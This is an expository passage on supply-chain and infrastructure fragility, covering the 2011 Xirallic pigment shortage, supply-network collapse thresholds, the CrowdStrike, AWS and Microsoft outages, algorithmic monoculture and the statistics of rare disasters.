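Many manufacturers, like the British pension funds of 2022, keep small reserves because they expect to get what they need at short notice. Under just-in-time production, which Toyota developed after the Second World War, suppliers deliver parts shortly before workers fit them. The factory needs less storage space and ties up less money in stock. Workers also find a defective part within hours, before the supplier has made thousands more like it.

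Suppose a factory builds 1,000 cars a day, each from £10,000 of parts. Thirty days of parts would cost £300 million, and two days £20 million. If the firm's capital costs 8% a year, holding the smaller stock saves £22.4 million a year, before counting warehouse costs. The extra 28 days of parts would help only if deliveries stopped. If each day without production costs £2 million in lost profit, the extra stock could prevent a loss of up to £56 million. It would pay for itself only if long interruptions came more often than once every two and a half years.

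Stocking only a few critical parts can be much cheaper. If a pigment costs £5 per car and sixty days' supply costs £300,000, holding that stock costs £24,000 a year at the same 8% rate. But the firm has to know which parts are critical, as several of the world's largest car makers learned after an earthquake in 2011.

### The pigment factory

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake off the north-east coast of Japan caused a tsunami and the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. Car makers far from the coast soon ran short of parts. According to news reports collected in MIT CTL's *SC Response*, Honda had ten suppliers in the radiation zone around Fukushima and kept two assembly plants closed until at least 3 April.

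Competing car makers also turned out to depend on the same factory. The German company Merck KGaA produced Xirallic, a pigment that makes metallic paint glitter, at a single plant in Onahama, near Fukushima. CHEManager's *Automakers Face Paint Shortage After Japan Quake* (2011) listed Chrysler, Toyota, General Motors and Ford among the users. Most of this dependence was indirect. Just Auto reported that Merck shipped the pigment to paint makers such as BASF, so it was a second-tier supplier (a supplier's supplier) to the car makers.

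A car maker could buy paint from several companies and still be vulnerable to the failure of a single factory. If it has four independent suppliers and each fails to deliver 5% of the time, all four fail together about once in 160,000 times. But if all four need a pigment from one factory, and that factory is shut 1% of the time, the car maker gets no paint at least once in 100 times.

Chrysler limited orders in ten colours, and Ford dealers could no longer order several large models in black, according to International Business Times' *Automakers face paint shortage after Japan quake*. A Toyota spokesman said that, as far as he knew, Toyota had not restricted orders. Merck said it would be difficult to move Xirallic production elsewhere. SCI's *In the aftermath of the Japanese quake* (2011) attributes the plant's closure mainly to the loss of electricity and other utilities and to the nearby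 nuclear accident, so a sturdier building would not have kept it open. Merck restarted the plant on 8 May, 58 days after the earthquake, and expected regular output in June. CHEManager's *Merck Resumes Xirallic Production in Japan* describes the restart as ahead of schedule.

Thin stocks made the shortage begin sooner, but it lasted because there was only one plant. Merck had built the plant in 2000 and expanded it twice, as expanding a plant is often cheaper than building a second one. Merck also held the patent, which left car makers with few alternatives. The damage was modest because customers could choose another colour. Afterwards, car makers pressed their suppliers to find second sources and hold more stock.

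### How far the shock spread in Japan

Other products besides the pigment also ran short. *Supply Chain Disruptions* (Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues, 2020) measured how the disruption spread across the Japanese economy. The researchers used a credit-reporting agency's records of who bought from whom, which covered roughly half of all firms in Japan, and matched the firms' addresses to a map of the damage. They then compared sales growth over the following year between firms with trading links to the disaster area and firms more distant from it in the supply network.

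| Firms linked to the disaster area | Reduction in sales growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Customers | 3.8 |
| Suppliers | 3.1 |
| Customers' customers | 2.8 |
| Suppliers' suppliers | 2.1 |

Customers lost sales because they could not get parts, and suppliers lost orders. The effect weakened with distance but was still noticeable among firms that had never dealt directly with anyone in the area.

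The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of Japan's output, so the fall of 2.2 percentage points in their growth would by itself have lowered national growth by about 0.1 points. Carvalho and colleagues used a model of the whole economy to estimate the full effect at 0.47 points. When they removed the links between firms inside and outside the disaster area, the estimate fell to 0.21 points, which means those supply links more than doubled the estimated damage.

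The national figure depends on assumptions about how easily firms can replace one input with another, which Carvalho and colleagues estimated from the same disaster. Schnell and Weinstein link the long slump in industrial production to a lasting fall in energy output, an explanation Carvalho and colleagues consider complementary to their own. The loss of 0.47 percentage points is small compared with the typical year-to-year variation in Japan's growth, which was 2.4 points. Carvalho and colleagues estimate that the chance of a major earthquake in the Tokai region within 30 years is over 10%, and that it could cut growth by up to 2.17 points because the region is a hub of Japanese manufacturing.

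### American firms with damaged suppliers

*Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks* (Barrot and Sauvagnat, 2016) covers 30 years of major natural disasters in the United States, so its results don't depend on a single earthquake that might be unusual. Listed American companies must name any customer that accounts for more than 10% of their sales. Barrot and Sauvagnat used these disclosures to find firms with a supplier in a county struck by a disaster, and compared the change in those firms' sales growth with that of other firms.

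A disaster at one supplier lowered the customer's sales growth by 2 to 3 percentage points. The customer did not make up the lost sales later, and its shares lost about 1% of their value. For every dollar of sales that the suppliers lost, their customers lost $2.40. Barrot and Sauvagnat found no such effect between firms that had traded with each other at other times but not when the disaster struck, so a fall in demand for both firms' products is unlikely to explain the losses.

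Barrot and Sauvagnat found that customers' sales fell significantly only when the damaged supplier made a specific input, meaning one that is hard to buy elsewhere. They judged specificity by the type of good and by the supplier's research spending and patents. When the input was specific, the customer's other suppliers also lost sales, much as a car maker that cannot get brakes stops buying seats.

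The sample includes only suppliers with a large customer, so the $2.40 figure may not apply to the whole economy, although Barrot and Sauvagnat got similar results from another dataset on links that also covered unlisted companies. This study and the Japanese one measure how links between firms spread damage. They are weaker evidence about just-in-time production, because a long enough interruption can also spread damage between firms with ample stocks.

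### Five inputs with four suppliers each

The losses in Japan and the United States grew as they spread, but production continued. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2020) describes conditions in which production might stop. In its model, every firm needs *m* different inputs and has *n* potential suppliers for each. The link to each supplier works with probability *x*, and fails if, for example, a shipment is late or someone misunderstands an order. A firm can produce only if it gets each input from at least one supplier.

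Let *r* be the probability that a supplier is able to produce. A given supplier then delivers with probability *xr*, and all *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xr*)^*n*. The firm gets that input with probability 1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*, and gets all *m* inputs with that probability raised to the power *m*. In a very long supply chain, a firm is in the same position as its suppliers, so it must be equally reliable:

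*r* = (1 − (1 − *xr*)^*n*)^*m*

The table gives the highest solution for a product with five inputs and four potential suppliers of each.

| Probability that a link works (*x*) | Share of firms able to produce (*r*) |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 99% |
| 0.75 | 97% |
| 0.70 | 93% |
| 0.68 | 86% |
| 0.67 | 0% |

When the probability that a supply link works falls from 0.90 to 0.70, links become three times as likely to fail, yet most firms are barely affected because they have backups. At a probability of about 0.678, some 82% of firms can still produce. Just below that, the model's only solution is one in which no firm can produce.

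The collapse builds up along the chain. Firms at the start use standard goods that they can buy anywhere, so they can always produce. If *x* is 0.6, 88% of firms can produce at the next stage and 77% at the one after that. Over the following four stages, the share falls to 65%, 48%, 22% and 2%. Each stage has less reliable suppliers than the one before, and the decline speeds up once most of the backup suppliers have failed too.

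The fall is abrupt only in very long chains. If *x* is 0.67, just below the threshold, about 85% of firms at the sixth stage can still produce. In a real economy, production would therefore fall steeply as *x* declines, but not all at once. A supplier that can draw on stocks does not need deliveries from further up the chain, so stocks in effect shorten the chain. Just-in-time production removes these stocks, which can lengthen the chain and make the fall steeper.

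The threshold also depends on the product's design. Adding a fifth potential supplier for each input would lower it from 0.68 to 0.58, whereas adding a sixth input would raise it to 0.70.

### Why firms may stop near the edge

Firms can make their links to suppliers more reliable by visiting them, checking unusual instructions or finding extra partners, but this costs money. Suppose every link works with probability 0.70 and about 93% of firms can produce. If one firm cuts its spending and the probability for its own links falls to 0.67, it can still produce 90% of the time, and the saving may be worth more than the lost sales. If every firm does the same, production in a long chain eventually fails. The harm that each firm's cuts do to its customers is an externality.

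Elliott and colleagues proved that this can leave an economy at the threshold under a range of conditions, not only by unlucky coincidence. When suppliers are very reliable, a firm can count on its backups and spend less on each link. As more firms do this, suppliers become less reliable and spending on links becomes worthwhile again. If production is only moderately profitable compared with the cost of maintaining links, these two effects balance at the threshold. If profits are higher, firms settle safely above it.

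A planner choosing for the whole economy would never stop at the threshold, because spending a little more would prevent an enormous loss. An economy at the threshold copes well with isolated shocks such as a fire or a strike, but a credit squeeze that makes every link slightly less reliable could stop most production.

The theory is hard to test on real economies, partly because it is difficult to observe how much effort firms put into their links. Elliott and colleagues mention evidence that supply relationships broke down in the former Soviet Union when central planning ended, but that was a large shock, so it does not show that a small one could do the same. The model also assumes that firms cannot strengthen their links during a crisis, and that a firm missing one input produces nothing. The second assumption does not always hold, since Chrysler could still build cars in other colours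 when it was short of a paint pigment.

### Fast recoveries

Firms can sometimes replace a lost supplier quickly. In February 1997, a fire at the Japanese parts maker Aisin destroyed the factory that made nearly all of Toyota's brake-fluid valves. Toyota had only a few hours' stock and had to close most of its Japanese assembly lines. Other suppliers, some of which had never made the valve, improvised production with whatever machines they had, and the lines were running again within about a week.

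Just-in-time production had left Toyota almost no stock, but it probably also helped the company recover, because suppliers who deliver several times a day know their customer's needs well and have good reason to help. In the terms used earlier for hospitals, the system was resilient to the fire but not robust to it. The valve was also simple enough for other firms to copy, unlike a patented pigment. Some firms adapted in 2011 too. An earlier version of the study by Carvalho and colleagues found that firms with trading partners in the affected areas tended to form new links.

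Other firms have fared worse. Elliott and colleagues cite a fire in March 2000 at a Philips semiconductor plant, which deprived the phone maker Ericsson of critical chips. Ericsson lost sales estimated at several hundred million dollars and later left the mobile phone business. They also describe two strikes at General Motors parts plants in 1998, which shut 100 other parts plants and then 26 assembly plants and cut the company's earnings by $2.83 billion.

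### Would bringing production home help?

After the pandemic, some politicians wanted to shorten supply chains by making more goods at home. This would protect a country from foreign shocks but leave it more exposed to domestic ones. If a country's own supply typically varies by 4% a year and it buys half of what it needs from another country whose supply is equally variable, the combined supply varies by only 2.8%, as long as the two countries' bad years are independent. Trade gives no protection if their bad years always coincide.

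*Diversification Through Trade* (Caselli, Koren and colleagues, 2019) compared the benefit of having suppliers and customers in many countries with a well-known drawback of trade, that it encourages countries to specialise, which exposes them to trouble in a few industries. The study modelled 25 countries and 24 sectors between 1972 and 2007. On average, national income was 36% less volatile than it would have been if trade barriers had stayed at their early-1970s level. The benefit of trading with many countries was about eight times as large as the effect of specialisation, which raised volatility in only slightly more than half of the countries.

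This is good evidence that global trade doesn't necessarily make economies less stable. But volatility mostly reflects ordinary ups and downs, not rare disasters. The study stopped before the financial crisis and left out shocks to individual large firms, which Caselli and colleagues acknowledge could matter more if trade concentrates production. Studies that compare countries directly, without such a model, have given mixed results.

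The pandemic tested trade differently because it struck nearly every country. The economist Barthélémy Bonadio and colleagues simulated its effect on 64 countries and attributed about a quarter of the fall in output to global supply chains. But they found that relying on domestic inputs would not have helped most countries, because lockdowns disrupted those too.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reported in *Elevated risks require co-ordinated efforts to strengthen supply chains* (2025) that policies to bring production home could cut world trade by over 18% and world output by more than 5%, and would make output less stable in more than half of the economies it studied. Shocks in domestic industries often did more damage than foreign ones. An earlier OECD paper, *Shocks in a Highly Interlinked Global Economy* (2024), found that most foreign disruptions had minimal effects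 on domestic output, although several at once could badly affect particular industries, especially in manufacturing.

These results can be consistent with the $2.40 lost for every dollar in the American study because the two kinds of research measure different things. The OECD's model covers whole industries and allows them to adjust. It can show that a country has many sources of chemicals without revealing that one pigment comes from a single factory. Barrot and Sauvagnat studied individual firms soon after a disaster, when a specific input is hardest to replace. Trade can therefore make a country's total output steadier while some of its firms depend on one distant plant, and those firms would still depend on a single plant if it moved home.

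Import sources have also become less varied. The OECD found that the number of products that countries import from a limited range of suppliers was 50% higher in the early 2020s than in the late 1990s. Almost all the increase came from countries outside the OECD. China's contribution to this concentration rose from 5% to 30% over 25 years, while the combined contribution of the United States, Germany and Japan halved to 15%.

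### Stockpiling in 2026

In 2026, the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries roughly a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade as well as natural gas and fertiliser. Fighting resumed there in July, before supply chains had absorbed the costs of the earlier conflict (Malawista, 2026, *Renewed Hostilities in the Strait of Hormuz*). A second supplier helps little in such a crisis if its ships must use the same strait.

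Firms responded by holding more stock. *The Iran war has companies stockpiling like the Pentagon* (Occhino, 2026) reports that the Swiss packaging company SIG built up €80 million of extra inventory in the first half of the year, and that 81% of businesses surveyed by BSI, the British standards body, were stockpiling or about to start. *The end of 'just in time'?* (Hussain, 2026) describes a similar change in Asia after three shocks in six years: Covid, the war in Ukraine and the war with Iran.

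The survey does not show whether firms had kept the stocks they built after 2020. Firms that were stockpiling may have been replacing reserves they had run down since the pandemic, or adding to reserves they still had. The figures also do not measure lost production, so they are better evidence of how worried firms were than of how much damage the disruption did.

The extra stock is expensive. Daly (2026), in *Strait of Hormuz Forces Inventory Increase*, reported that finance chiefs faced higher inventory costs and waited longer to recover the cash they had spent. Managers will therefore be tempted to cut the stocks again after a few quiet years. Stockpiling during a shortage can also worsen the shortage for everyone else, much as banks deepened the 2008 crisis by holding on to cash.

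Higher costs may also reduce the number of suppliers. Arete News' *Hormuz disruption risks squeezing smaller firms out of supply chains* (2026) reports a warning from the UN's trade and development agency that trade could recover but become more concentrated, because smaller firms were facing higher costs. In Elliott and colleagues' model, losing potential suppliers brings the threshold for collapse closer, even if the remaining links are just as reliable. Better digital records could help firms identify shared suppliers, but the OECD warns that digital supply chains may themselves come to rely on a few global service providers.

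## Software and cloud services that many organisations share

Thousands of organisations can depend on one piece of software, much as several car makers depended on one pigment factory. The organisations usually have a good reason, because a specialist supplier can run email, storage or security more reliably than most of them could alone. But when the supplier's service fails, it fails for all its customers at once.

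Suppose 100 firms each run their own email system, and each system is down 1% of the time, independently of the others. The firms then switch to a shared service that is down only 0.1% of the time.

| | 100 separate systems | One shared service |
|---|---|---|
| Time each firm is without email | 88 hours a year | 9 hours a year |
| Time with at least ten firms down at once | About 2 seconds a year | 9 hours a year |
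| Average harm, if proportional to the number of firms down | 1 | 0.1 |
| Average harm, if proportional to the square of that number | 2 | 10 |

Every firm gets a service that is ten times as reliable. If ten simultaneous outages cause ten times as much harm as one, society gains as much as the firms do. But if firms normally cover for each other, as hospitals do when they take each other's patients, harm grows faster than the number of firms that are down. In the last row, the shared service causes five times as much harm as the separate systems. Splitting the firms between two equally reliable services would halve that harm.

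An individual firm has little reason to consider the last row when it chooses a supplier. It may even prefer to be down at the same time as its competitors, because its customers then have nowhere else to go.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike makes Falcon, a program that large organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and loads early so that it can catch malicious software that starts early. An error in this part can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike can respond quickly to new kinds of attack because it sends out new detection rules as data files, without changing the program itself.

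CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure of 19 July 2024 to a type of rule, introduced that February, that could examine 21 pieces of information when Falcon supplied only 20. The tests didn't detect the mismatch because they used a wildcard, which accepts any value, for the 21st item, so Falcon never had to look it up. The first rules of this type that CrowdStrike sent to customers also used the wildcard, so their success didn't show that a rule without it would work.

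On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific value for the 21st item. The company's checking software approved the rule because it was also written as if Falcon would supply 21 items. On customers' computers, Falcon tried to read the 21st item, which did not exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike had not released the rule in stages. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then more than eight million computers had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was out of proportion to that share because CrowdStrike's customers ran so many critical services.

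Withdrawing the file did not repair the computers that had already crashed. GeekWire reported that staff had to start them in safe mode, a restricted way of running Windows, and delete the file. They could not do this over the internet, so they had to go to each machine in person. Ten days after the update, about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows were back online.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the outage's effect on American hospitals by repeatedly checking whether their systems responded over the internet. They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Of the 1,098 services that went down, 239 were directly relevant to patient care, such as access to health records and fetal monitoring. Most services recovered within six hours, but some took more than two days. This method can detect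 that a system is unreachable, but not whether patients were harmed or staff found a workaround.

The CrowdStrike outage was a correlated failure without a cascade. The computers all crashed because they had received the same file, and no computer's crash caused another's. A hospital's backup server would not have helped if it also ran Falcon.

The pursuit of performance explains part of the failure. Sending a rule to everyone at once protects customers sooner, but releasing it to 1% of the machines first might have limited the crashes to about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to install new rules. But Falcon also lacked a routine check to stop it reading beyond the end of the list. Such a check takes almost no computing time, so leaving it out was a mistake rather than a decision to trade safety for speed.

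### When the backup system causes the outage

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing and storage to other companies. In October 2025, a failure in its Northern Virginia region disrupted Slack, Snapchat and many other services for over 15 hours, according to ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025). The fault was in a system that AWS had built to keep its services available.

The trouble began with DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. Computers find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's address book. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, one program regularly draws up a plan of which addresses to list, and three copies of a second program apply the plans. AWS runs the three copies independently, in separate groups of data centres, so that the work can continue if one fails.

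On 19 October, one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but while it worked, a second copy put a much newer plan into effect. The slow copy then overwrote the new plan with its old one. The second copy, which had begun deleting outdated plans, then deleted the one the slow copy had just installed. DynamoDB's main address in the region no longer led to any server, and none of the three copies could repair it. Engineers restored the addresses by hand more than two and a half hours later.

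Other parts of AWS took much longer to recover. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that its attempts timed out before they finished, and it then added new attempts to the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, and eventually they limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

Automatic health checks, which are supposed to take faulty equipment out of service, caused further trouble. They began testing new servers before the servers' network settings had arrived, so healthy equipment failed the tests and the system removed capacity that customers needed. Engineers restored the capacity by switching off the automatic removal.

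This fits Perrow's argument that safeguards can create new kinds of accident. If AWS had run only one copy of the second program, copies could not have interfered with each other, but AWS would have had no replacement if that one failed. An account of one outage cannot show how many others the extra copies had prevented. AWS planned to switch the automated DNS system back on after correcting the timing fault, and to limit how much capacity the health checks could remove.

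Customers who kept copies in other regions could still reach their data, although updates to and from Virginia were delayed. However, some services elsewhere depended on Virginia in ways their users might not have expected. A defect in Redshift, a data-analysis service, left some customers in every region unable to run queries for about an hour and a half.

### Microsoft's email outage of November 2026

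On 12 November 2026, an outage at Microsoft took down Exchange Online, its email service for organisations, for almost 18 hours. This outage is a clearer example of a cascade, and people outside Microsoft could watch it spread. Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) compares Microsoft's explanation with internet traffic measured at many broadband providers.

Three things had gone wrong in the gateway, the group of servers that connects users to Exchange:

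- A code change in July had introduced a bug that made processor cores wait for one another under heavy load. Microsoft's load tests missed it because they used smaller servers with fewer cores.
- About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, Teams, had switched to the same gateway.
- Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service, for scheduled maintenance according to CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe*.

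Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said the reduced capacity had no impact on its own (ABC News, *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage*, 2026). But at the busiest time of the American day, the three problems together made servers stop responding. The gateway redirected their traffic to the remaining servers, which made those more likely to fail too.

Suppose 100 servers can each handle 25% more than their usual traffic. With 14 out of service, the other 86 each carry about 16% more than usual, which is within their limit. If seven more fail, the remaining 79 must each carry 27% more, and all are overloaded. At Microsoft, more than 80% of the gateway's servers eventually stopped responding. Microsoft divides its network into partitions to contain such failures, but the partitions did not stop this one. Exchange traffic collapsed around the world within about 20 minutes.

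The cascade also made recovery difficult. Phones and computers kept trying to reconnect, which raised connection attempts to as much as 68% above normal. Whenever servers came back, the waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. In the example, 100 repaired servers can handle 125% of the usual traffic. If demand has risen to 168% of the usual level, the service stays down even though every server works and the original fault is gone.

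Computer scientists call this a metastable failure. The service resembles Holling's grassland, which could settle into more than one stable state. With the same servers and users, it can either run normally or remain overloaded, and removing the original cause of the overload is not enough to return it to normal.

According to Infoblox's traffic data, Teams, OneDrive and SharePoint kept working normally for most users because they could switch to other routes. Exchange had no other route. The outage therefore supports the case for slack and variety, although a test on full-sized servers might also have prevented it.

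### Systems that expect parts to fail

Computing also provides a strong counterexample to the idea that efficiency creates fragility. In the early 1960s, the engineer Paul Baran proposed a communications network that could survive the loss of many of its parts. It would divide messages into small blocks and send each one along whatever route was working. The internet uses a similar method, called packet switching. Packets can go around a broken link, so the network does not need every link to be extremely reliable. Many users can also share the same links, which makes the network cheaper to run than one that reserves a line for each conversation.

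Replicated storage likewise improves ordinary performance while protecting against failures. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, about an earlier outage, explains that DynamoDB spreads its data over many servers, both to make access consistently fast and to keep copies in case some are lost.

Suppose a company keeps three copies of its data on cheap disks. Each disk has a 5% chance of failing in a given year, and the company replaces a failed disk within a day. If the disks fail independently, the chance of losing all three copies in a year is about 3 in a billion. One expensive disk with a 1% chance of failure would be far less safe. But if a faulty program also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deleting every copy that year, the company is more than 30,000 times as likely to lose its data as it would be from disk failures alone.

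Extra copies and alternative routes protect against faults that affect only some parts of a system and that the rest can detect, such as a dead disk or a cut cable. They offer much less protection in the following cases:

- **The copies rely on something they share.** When one of Cloudflare's three main data centres near Portland had power problems in 2023, much of the internet company's system survived as planned. Tokar (2026), in *Three Data Centers, One Failure Domain*, explains that the trouble came from services that still had a critical dependency in common.
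- **Every copy receives the same wrong instruction.** In February 2026, a Cloudflare clean-up program read an empty value as an order to remove everything, and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses, according to Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*.
- **One event hits several sites.** Drone strikes in March 2026 damaged several AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and customers had to move their work elsewhere.
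- **The failure increases demand on the parts that remain.** Early versions of the internet had this problem in 1986, when computers kept resending lost data over links that were already full. Engineers then made computers slow down when data went missing.

The change made after 1986 suggests that designers can protect a shared network against a new kind of fault without giving up its efficiency, although they had to see the fault first.

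### When everyone uses the same accurate algorithm

Sharing a tool can make a group's decisions worse even when nothing breaks. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

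In a small example of how this can go wrong, one of three candidates is excellent and the other two are equally poor. A recruiter ranks the excellent candidate first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 55% of the time, second 25% and third 20%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | The other firm uses its recruiter | The other firm uses the algorithm |
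|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 40.6% | 39.1% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 40.0% chance of hiring the excellent candidate, compared with 40.6% if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the second choice. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a poor candidate first, the firm that hires second has to choose from the rest of the same faulty list. Its own recruiter would judge the candidates independently and might rank the excellent one first. Both firms would still be better off using the algorithm if it were accurate enough, for example if it ranked the excellent candidate first 60% of the time and second 25%.

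Kleinberg and Raghavan's result concerns performance in normal times, so it does not show that optimisation makes rare disasters worse. It does show that shared algorithms need not improve decisions in such times, which removes one defence of them.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on this loss in a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best combination of choices would achieve. In the example above, the firms lose only about 1.5% compared with both using recruiters. But the guarantee requires that, for any two candidates, each source of advice is more likely to rank them correctly than incorrectly. It weakens as advice becomes more systematically biased, and in the extreme case the loss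 has no limit.

Financial authorities worry that banks and investors could make the same mistakes if they rely on the same AI models. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in a widely used model could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks, and that firms using similar models to trade might all react the same way in a crisis. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, highlighted the industry's dependence on a small number of AI suppliers. These warnings concern possible events rather than losses that have already occurred. The danger resembles that of banks holding the same assets before 2008, but a shared model could be harder to spot because two banks can use it without owning any of the same assets.

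## Why these weaknesses are hard to see in advance

Many of the systems described earlier looked healthy shortly before they failed. Spain's grid passed its security calculations on the morning of the 2025 blackout, and NASA had completed 24 safe Shuttle flights before Challenger's final launch. Statistics and complexity science offer several reasons why such weaknesses stay hidden, some more convincing than others. A rival explanation is that people often knew about the weakness and did nothing.

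### What twenty quiet years can prove

If a system has a 0.1% chance of disaster each year, its chance of getting through 20 years without one is 0.999²⁰, or 0.98. If the yearly risk is 1%, the chance is still 0.82. The second system is ten times as dangerous, but the first is only 1.2 times as likely to go 20 years without a disaster. Someone who initially thought a system was equally likely to be either type should, after 20 disaster-free years, put the chance that it is the safer type at about 54%. It would take around 250 disaster-free years to raise the odds to ten to one in favour of the safer type.

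At the usual 95% confidence level, 20 years without a failure rule out only a yearly risk above about 14%. Ruling out a risk above 1% would take nearly 300 years. Records from similar systems can help, since 100 power plants build up 2,000 plant-years in two decades. But if all 100 use the same control software, they add much less information about a fault in that software, because one event could trigger it at every plant.

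Cirillo and Taleb (2015) apply this reasoning to war in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. They collected 565 conflicts since AD 1 that each caused more than 3,000 casualties. Conflicts with at least 5 million casualties came 93 years apart on average, so Cirillo and Taleb consider the sixty years without one before 2015 far too short to show that such wars have become less likely. If these wars come at random and at a constant rate, any sixty-year period has a 52% chance of containing none.

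The result depends on how they count casualties. Scaling casualties to today's world population, which gives ancient wars more weight, reduces the average gap to 35 years and the chance of sixty quiet years to 18%. Sixty quiet years would then be better evidence of a decline, though still not strong. They add that the data are not evidence against a decline either. A short quiet record cannot show that a system is safe or give reason to think it dangerous.

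### Averages that miss the worst year

Suppose a network loses £1 million in an ordinary year and £1 billion in one year out of 200. Its true average loss is about £6 million a year. There is a 90% chance that a 20-year record contains no bad year, in which case the network's manager calculates an average loss of £1 million. If the record does contain one, the calculated average is about £51 million or more. Across many such networks these errors cancel out, but about nine managers in ten underestimate their average loss by a factor of six.

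The same thing happens with smoother distributions. With a bell curve, half of all observations are better than the true average. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (2013) puts the share at more than 90% for a power law with an exponent of 1.15, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of causes produce 80% of effects. For a lognormal distribution, which has a thinner tail, the share is 69% or 84%, depending on how spread out it is.

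*Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) calls the true average the "shadow" mean and recommends estimating it from the shape of the tail. The analyst uses the data to work out that shape, then calculates an average that accounts for events larger than any yet seen.

Cirillo and Taleb estimated the shadow mean for war casualties, which is the average implied by a curve fitted to the data. The tail of their data was so heavy that the fitted curve had an infinite average, which is impossible because no war can kill more people than exist. They therefore stretched the scale so that the world's population, 7.2 billion, corresponded to infinity, fitted the curve on that scale, and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 145,000 casualties in today's terms, the average of the recorded data was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. With other cut-offs, the shadow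 mean was 1.85 to 2.88 times the recorded average.

Randomly removing up to a tenth of the larger conflicts hardly changed the estimate, which is reassuring given how unreliable ancient casualty figures are. But no war in the record killed more than 19% of humanity, and on the fitted curve, wars deadlier than that contribute roughly 19 million deaths to the shadow mean. That is about the whole difference between the shadow mean and the plain average, so the correction depends on assuming that the curve continues beyond the data. This is more cautious than assuming such wars cannot happen, but the exact ratio between the two averages deserves little confidence. The reasons to distrust the plain average are much stronger than the reasons to accept any particular replacement.

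### More combinations than anyone can test

Some disasters happen only when several faults occur at once, as in Microsoft's email outage. A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 possible pairs of failures and about 166 million sets of three. An engineer who could simulate one combination per second would need about six days to test all the pairs, just over five years for the sets of three, and about 1,300 years for the sets of four. Timing adds further possibilities. The AWS outage of 2025 happened only because one program ran slowly at the wrong moment.

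Despite these numbers, testing a random sample of combinations is often enough to find a dangerous one. In grids simulated by Kornbluth and colleagues, removing two random lines overloaded others about 3% of the time. At that rate, 100 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous pair. Random testing is likely to fail when dangerous combinations are rare. If only ten of the 499,500 pairs are dangerous, 10,000 random tests have just an 18% chance of finding any of them.

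Engineers can search more efficiently by starting with components that share a supplier, a building or a power source, but the search can still be hard. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) looks for the smallest set of failures that would bring down a power grid and the communications network that controls it. An exact, fast method exists if the dependencies always run both ways. If they can run in one direction only, the problem is NP-complete, meaning nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. Faster methods exist for this case, but they may miss the smallest set.

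Carlson and Doyle argue that it is hard to predict which details a highly optimised system depends on. They add that good design makes a complicated system look simple, so non-experts underestimate how much the design matters. Drivers rarely think about lanes and traffic rules, but without them roads would jam at far lower traffic volumes.

### Networks that collapse all at once

In some models damage does not grow steadily, so managers may not be able to watch it build and stop in time. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, studied two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and its communications system. Each node has a partner in the other network, and it works only if that partner works and it is still connected to the main body of its own network.

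When some nodes in one network fail at random, their partners in the second network fail too. This cuts off other nodes in the second network, whose partners in the first then fail, and so on. For random networks with an average of *k* links per node, *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) gives the share of nodes that must survive the first failure to prevent total collapse as 1/*k* for a single network and 2.4554/*k* for two that depend on each other. With four links per node, these thresholds are 25% and 61.4%. The table shows how much of each network keeps working.

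| Nodes that survive the first failure | Still working in a single network | Still working in two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 84% |
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |

An operator who had only seen failures of up to 20% of the nodes would notice little difference between the two designs. Even a collapse already under way may be hard to notice. In simulations with 128,000 nodes just below the threshold, the number of working nodes stayed almost level through many rounds of failures, then suddenly dropped to zero.

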